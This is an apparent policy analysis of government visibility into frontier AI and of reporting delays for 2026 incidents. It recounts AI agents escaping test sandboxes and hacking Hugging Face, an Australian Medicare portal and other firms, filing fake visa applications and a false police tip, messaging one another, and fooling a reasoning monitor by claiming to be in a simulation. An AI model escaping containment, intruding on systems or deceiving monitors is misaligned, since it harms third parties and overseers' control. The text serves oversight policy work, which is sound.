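Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot responded to the rules before they were final by releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. A company has to measure an ability to reduce it deliberately, so these developers probably hold results that officials would like to see. There is no published record of whether they handed them over. The episode shows that the Chinese government can change what companies release without first knowing exactly what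 their models can do.

### Expertise in one place, authority in another

China has people who can test models. The best-known official programme belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* described the programme's tests as covering gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". CAICT has since added tests of coding models and the tools that developers use.

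In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now known internationally as Z.AI). It rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but the results were mostly anonymous, so readers could not tell which companies had built the two high-risk models. A later CAICT report said that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful content tripled under attacks designed to provoke harmful answers, so the institute had evidently tested more than whether models refuse when asked directly.

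For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The programme included a measure of how independently AI can write code. Companies choose whether to take part, as they do with CAISI, and CAICT cannot keep a model off the market. That power belongs to the CAC, which is separate from the industry ministry. If CAICT found something alarming, it would have to persuade another agency to act, much as CAISI had to rely on others in the Commerce Department.

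Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities are also working on a state-led safety benchmark. It addresses data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that models make with confidence. Both matter to users, but a model that scored well on them could still be good at hacking.

Foreign officials looking for a Chinese version of UK AISI usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing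 Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their work covers catastrophic risks, for example by testing whether a model gives advice on making dangerous chemicals.

Singer and colleagues explain the choice of a network partly by domestic politics, since it let the government include several prestigious institutions without favoring one. The network also gave China a voice on frontier risks without imposing binding safety requirements, which might have slowed its developers when the leadership was promoting AI as a source of growth. They think the government probably supported the network more because it wanted to take part in global discussions than because it feared catastrophe, though some of the scientists involved do seem worried.

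Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) finds no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks outside CnAISDA either. The CAC controls online content and algorithms. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the planning agency directs investment, and the science ministry funds research. The police and the state security ministry handle cyber threats, and the armed forces oversee military uses. Diplomats represent China abroad but lack the rank or technical staff to direct the other bodies. Each body can claim part of the subject, but none combines expertise in testing frontier models with authority over national security, industry and diplomacy.

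The analysis finds a similar split in the United States, but American testers have closer working relations with developers and with the security agencies. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. Chinese technical institutes don't appear to have an equivalent arrangement. The Asia Society has good evidence that no civilian agency is responsible for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it can't rule out a classified programme in the state security ministry or the armed forces, which would leave few public traces.

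Foreign testers have sometimes understood Chinese models as well as any known Chinese agency has. British and American officials assessed Kimi K3's cyber abilities within a week of its introduction, and the model later broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. But Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model, so outsiders cannot download and test the full version. If more Chinese developers do the same, foreign governments will depend more on what the Chinese government knows and is willing to tell them.

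### What Beijing may hear informally

Chinese leaders can seek information beyond what developers file. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, so the security services could ask a developer about an unreleased model with far fewer legal obstacles than an American or British official would face. Companies must also provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate inside them.

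The state also has more specific links to some developers. In 2021 state entities, including a fund backed by the CAC, bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. According to Singer and colleagues, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping after the company released its R1 model in January 2025. The Asia Society reports that military innovation groups in several cities track commercial breakthroughs and pass relevant findings upwards. It also thinks that AI warnings from the CAC could reach the leadership quickly, because Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, sits on the party commission above it.

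These powers, meetings and investments are documented, but it is an inference that the government uses them to learn of test results showing dangerous capabilities. A director at ByteDance might see figures on unreleased models every month, or might focus mainly on news and video content, the CAC's traditional concern. Liang could have described DeepSeek's unreleased work to Xi in detail, or spent the meeting talking about chips and growth.

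The inference is strongest for broad facts that senior executives know. Beijing can probably find out which companies are training very large models, how much computing power they have and when they expect to release something, since state investors and planners need this information too. The inference is weaker for a failed test or a small escape, which engineers may not have explained even to their own managers. Party officials inside a company may lack the technical training to recognise such an event, and a local government that has invested in the company has a reason to hope it is not serious.

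A large Chinese company does not always tell its government first when it finds a security flaw. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry said it heard about the flaw on 9 December from other cybersecurity organisations. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months.

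Alibaba already had a party committee, extensive government contacts and a formal partnership with the ministry. Its engineer followed normal practice and told the people who could fix the software, but apparently nobody told Beijing. The case shows that having a channel to the government is weak evidence that information went through it. It doesn't prove that companies would stay silent about AI today, because they have presumably been more careful since the penalty.

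Officials may also have the power to demand information without knowing what to ask for. An intelligence officer can order a developer to hand over the results of its tests for biological weapons capabilities. But the officer will learn nothing if the company ran no such tests, and if the tests were poor, someone has to notice. An evaluator would make both the state's formal and informal powers more useful.

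### Three different gaps

The table compares what each home government learns through its known channels. It leaves out secret intelligence, which probably matters most in China and which outsiders know least about.

| Kind of information | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | CAISI and security agencies test models that developers submit voluntarily | UK AISI does the same, with a larger budget | Officials test public services mainly for content; technical institutes run voluntary tests |
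| Internal deployment | California receives summaries; federal agencies depend mainly on volunteers | Companies share what they choose | The main generative AI rules exempt it; ethics reviews may cover some projects |
| Safety measures | Testers attack safeguards; large developers publish frameworks under California law | Testers attack safeguards and some internal monitors | Companies submit blocking lists, labelling rules and test questions |
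| Incidents | State laws set narrow duties; federal requests have no known penalty | No law requires developers to report | Duties cover illegal content, misuse and damaging cyber incidents |

Beijing's legal powers have given it more knowledge of how companies control what the public can read, because that is what it asks them about. No public evidence shows that it knows more than London or Washington about what dangerous users could do with frontier models, and London may well know more about the models that developers have submitted to UK AISI. China's deadlines for reporting incidents are the shortest of the three countries', but they might not cover a control incident that causes no damage.

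Each government also has a different next step. Britain has testers but would need an act of Parliament to compel developers to report to them. The American federal government has testers too, but needs legislation and a way to bring scattered reports together. Beijing could designate an evaluator and tell developers to send it their results without passing a new AI law, and its export proposals give it a reason to do so. It would then need time to recruit specialists and build good tests.

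Of the three governments, China's is the hardest for other states to judge on what it doesn't know about its own developers. UK AISI publishes enough results to show roughly what its staff can measure. American laws and guidance are public, though the White House framework and many test results are not. Chinese filings show that a model passed but not how it behaved, CAICT mostly leaves out the names, and informal contacts leave no record. If a Chinese official told the US government that no developer had reported a dangerous model, American officials would not know whether anyone had asked the developers to look for one.

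## When governments learned of the incidents of 2026

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, most of the delay came before the developer realized something had happened. Once OpenAI or Anthropic identified an incident, it usually told those affected within days. The main exception is the Australian Medicare breach, where OpenAI took about a month. That case also matters most for international transparency, because the victim was a foreign government.

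The table gives the main dates, all in 2026 unless marked otherwise. "Unknown" means that the accounts discussed below don't give the date; a company may still have told officials privately.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to home government | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Unknown, but by 23 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
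| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the US | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | Unknown | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic model in a fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | August (2025, by one account) and May | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October |
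| Anthropic's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | By 9 October | 7 October | 9 October |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

### Hugging Face and the earlier warnings

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that only a few staff used and that the company never meant to release. Both ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, because they were looking for material that would help them with the test.

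Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems, which staff traced to the hacking tests. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event.

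The detection lag was nine days, counting from the first break-in on 11 July. That count is generous, because OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the problem. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

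OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time what the agents' messages to one another meant. It concedes that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. So the delay came partly from a failure to understand what staff had seen, and measured that way it lasted 55 days, from 26 May to 20 July. Better monitoring alone would not have eliminated the delay, because the monitoring worked on 27 June.

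METR and Redwood Research, another American research group, published a 91-page independent analysis in August. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins after the last missed warning and ends a week before OpenAI made the connection. The analysis concentrates on how the agents worked together, so the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes mainly from the company itself.

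It is harder to date when the US government learned of the incident. *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, Trump's main technology adviser, had been briefed and was following the situation. Reuters did not say who briefed him or when. If OpenAI told him on 20 July, the government knew a day before the public. If he was briefed after OpenAI's announcement, he could have learned the main facts from the news.

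### The 84 days before Australia heard

The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to Services Australia's Medicare statistics service, where it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the service's program files and settings and had created a small test file, but that its review found no evidence of access to patients' records.

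Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, dated the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, a gap of 84 days. Documents that the government later tabled in parliament allow a slightly more exact count. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, when it was still 18 June in San Francisco. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, also Australian time. The gap was therefore 83 days in Australian time, and the figure of 84 combines an American date with an Australian one.

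OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. This divides the delay as follows:

83 days = 54 days to detect + 29 days to report

The team may have found the breach before 12 August, so detection took at most 54 days and reporting at least 29. At least a third of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company needs some time to work out what an agent did, but it didn't need 29 days to tell Services Australia which portal to check. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint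 about the late notice and his promise to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent it to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency) that afternoon, and took the portal offline at 6 pm. They rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute both heard on 19 September, the institute after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it.

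The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened (54 + 29 + 9). The last nine days were a delay inside the receiving government, after the three lags between event and notice. A contact point agreed in advance and staffed around the clock could have removed most of that delay. A channel between governments can do this well, even when the developer sends the message.

This evidence does not show whether Washington knew before Canberra. Up to 19 September, Information Age's timeline includes no message from the American government, and it does not show whether OpenAI had told American officials. The Signals Directorate works closely with the NSA, but it first appears in the timeline five days after the email, when it learned of the incident and then asked OpenAI's Australian team for more information. If American officials already knew, they had apparently not told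 the Directorate, the Australian agency they would be most likely to tell.

A domestic reporting duty might have let the US government warn an ally if it did not know what had happened, but more reporting by OpenAI would not have helped if the government already knew and said nothing.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records for hacking tests in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. The company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The tests were supposed to have no internet connection, and the models were told they had none, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

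In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems and then used stolen credentials to go further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

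Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its post on 30 July, it had still not reached one of them. The other two had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. The earliest incident happened in April, at least 85 days before Anthropic identified it. The post does not mention telling any government.

In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, the company that built the test environments, had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered this question the first time. The answer would show whether the delay happened because nobody saw signs of the problem or, as at OpenAI, partly because people saw them but did not recognise what they meant.

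Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of tests, which the company found in August while assembling records for METR. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems. The incident had gone undetected for at least six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the four it already knew about.

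The company then looked for milder incidents, including some in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access, and found the 20 visa applications. The State Department didn't process any of them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that 19 of the applications date from August 2025 and one from May 2026, and that Anthropic told officials on 8 October. PJ Media is a partisan American outlet, and Hoefer gives the months without mentioning 2025. If PJ Media is right about the year, 19 applications went unnoticed for about 13 months, the longest lag in the table.

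Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its late-September findings to the Super Intelligence Force on 9 October. Anthropic therefore reported the visa applications about one to two and a half weeks after finding them. The home government was the victim of this incident, but officials appear to have learned of it from the company.

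On 18 July, a Claude model in an automated test came across a website that collects information about unsolved murders. It submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police, claiming to have seen someone in the area who matched a description. A spam filter stopped the tip before investigators saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* says Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. Police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

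Less is known about Google's case. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian-language report, says that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. Google publicly confirmed the case in September, at least three months later. Without the date of discovery, it is unclear how much of that time Google was unaware of it.

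### What a legal deadline would have changed

Four of the incidents have dates good enough to test the effect of a deadline. The next table shows how long it took those affected to hear about each incident, because it is mostly unknown when the home government was told. It then applies a rule that developers must give notice within three days of discovery. This is about as strict as the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois, although those states' laws require reports to state offices.

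| Incident | Days from event to discovery | Days from discovery to notice | Total | Total with a three-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 | At least 29 | 83 | Up to 57 |
| Anthropic's earliest of three | 85–114 | 3 | 88–117 | 88–117 |
| Philadelphia tip | 72 | 9 | 81 | 75 |

Under the deadline, Australia would have been told at least 26 days earlier and the Philadelphia police six days earlier. It would have made no difference in the other two cases, where the companies had already acted that fast. Even with instant reporting, Australia could have waited nearly eight weeks, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the breach.

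Gaining twenty-six days is still worthwhile when someone else's systems are open to attack. The Medicare portal had the same flaw the whole time OpenAI was preparing its account, and a human attacker could have found it too.

A company's own timetable for publishing incidents might partly serve the same purpose. OpenAI had said by 18 September, according to press reports that Australian officials were reading, that it would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If the 12 business days had run from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 28 August, almost two weeks sooner than it did. But OpenAI would decide when an incident was ready, and could argue that a case like Medicare needed more than a minor investigation.

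To shorten the detection lag, a law would have to regulate what companies do before they know of an incident. It could require companies to keep complete logs of their agents' activity and search those logs within a fixed time. If OpenAI had searched the logs of each run within 30 days, and the search had worked, it would have found the Medicare breach by 19 July. If it had also faced a three-day reporting deadline, Australia would have heard within 33 days.

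Anthropic's search of 481 million records suggests that reviews on this scale are practical, since software narrowed them to 2 per cent before Claude examined any. Making sure that the search works is harder. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the earlier incidents, it found that those that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Its live monitors, which can block an action, did better. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies tested their own new tools on incidents they already knew about, which is easier than catching a new one.

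Legislators could also count the reporting deadline from the first alert, even if the company does not yet understand it. At OpenAI, that would have been 27 June at the latest, two weeks before agents entered Hugging Face. But this would penalise companies for installing sensitive alarms, and officials would receive many reports of harmless events. Requiring companies to investigate every serious alert within a few days, and to record their reasons if they dismiss it, seems a better compromise.

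### One discovery led to the next

Most of these incidents came to light because Hugging Face noticed an attack and announced it. The announcement helped OpenAI interpret what it found on 20 July. OpenAI then reviewed its past runs and found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start a review, which found three incidents within two days, and later the fourth, the visa applications and the false tip. Until July, OpenAI and Anthropic each had evidence in their logs of break-ins they did not know about.

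A reporting duty can therefore shorten detection lags indirectly, because an early report can prompt other companies to search their records. The deadline does not help the first company notice its own incident. In a related argument for mandatory reporting, LawAI, a legal research institute, says that observing real incidents prepares governments for later ones and can settle disagreements about the risks.

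The effect depends on somebody passing the warning on. If OpenAI had reported in confidence to a state emergency office that did not share the report, Anthropic would have had no reason to start looking on 23 July. An agency that receives reports would need to send other developers a short warning, with or without the reporting company's name. Foreign governments could receive the same warning, which would help them examine their own systems even if they never learned whose agent was involved.

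Most of the victims could not have raised the alarm themselves. Hugging Face did, but Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had all missed the intrusions, and Philadelphia's spam filter did not recognise that an AI model had written the tip. Given these cases, a foreign government should not count on its own security staff to notice an incident before the developer does.

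### Near misses, and reports that end up in court

GovAI, a British think tank on AI governance, proposes extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early and candid reports, according to Hoefer. Near-miss reporting could have alerted officials before the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server, no outside organisation had yet suffered a known break-in from the hacking tests. If companies had been required to report such events within three days, officials would have had a report by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

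It is much less certain that a report would have prevented the attack. It would have reflected what OpenAI understood at the time, and OpenAI's leaders had not grasped the importance of the agents' communication. An official with reports from several companies might have recognised a pattern or filed OpenAI's report as a routine security problem. On 6 July, OpenAI did tell the maker of the server software about a flaw. Software companies have long had a routine for reporting flaws to one another, but there was no equivalent for reporting that a group of agents had found and used one.

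The fear of lawsuits that Kolt and colleagues described is strongest when a report is candid. Hoefer points out that a good report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. This worry is realistic. The Super Intelligence Force, which demands immediate disclosure, includes officials responsible for consumer protection, and an FTC spokesman announced the demand. The FTC was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company reports to the task force, it may be giving evidence to the agency investigating it.

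American aviation offers a partial answer. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can still prove the underlying facts with other evidence. An AI law could similarly protect a company's incident report but leave its logs available to a court. Victims could then still sue, which they could not do if reporting gave the company complete immunity.

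Protection becomes harder to guarantee once a report crosses a border. Congress could stop American plaintiffs from using a report, but it could not bind an Australian court or prosecutor. Australia opened an investigation into the Medicare breach. A developer might be frank with the US government only if it promised not to pass the report on. To avoid this, governments that exchange reports would have to agree on how the recipient may use them, or send only the basic facts abroad at first and the analysis later, under stronger protection. OpenAI spent part of its 29 days combining the facts with the analysis.

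### The incidents that no one can count

These figures cover only incidents that a developer or victim noticed and made public. The detection lag for an undiscovered incident is still growing, so the average for all incidents must be longer than the table's average, perhaps much longer. If developers missed as many incidents as they found, even the median lag would be unknown. The reporting lags have the same bias, because the table omits incidents that companies found and kept secret.

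The lags also depend on when the companies did their reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI searched years or months of records at roughly the same time, so older incidents have longer lags because they happened earlier. The January break-in was not necessarily harder to detect than the April one, even though it went unnoticed for longer. Both companies now monitor their agents more closely, so new incidents may have much shorter lags, and the 2026 figures would then be a poor forecast.

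The table is also incomplete for the companies it covers. It omits six more incidents that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September, as well as UK AISI's own runs in July. Developers that have published no such review may have had fewer incidents, or may not have searched. The table includes no Chinese developers, but that is not evidence that their agents stayed within their limits.
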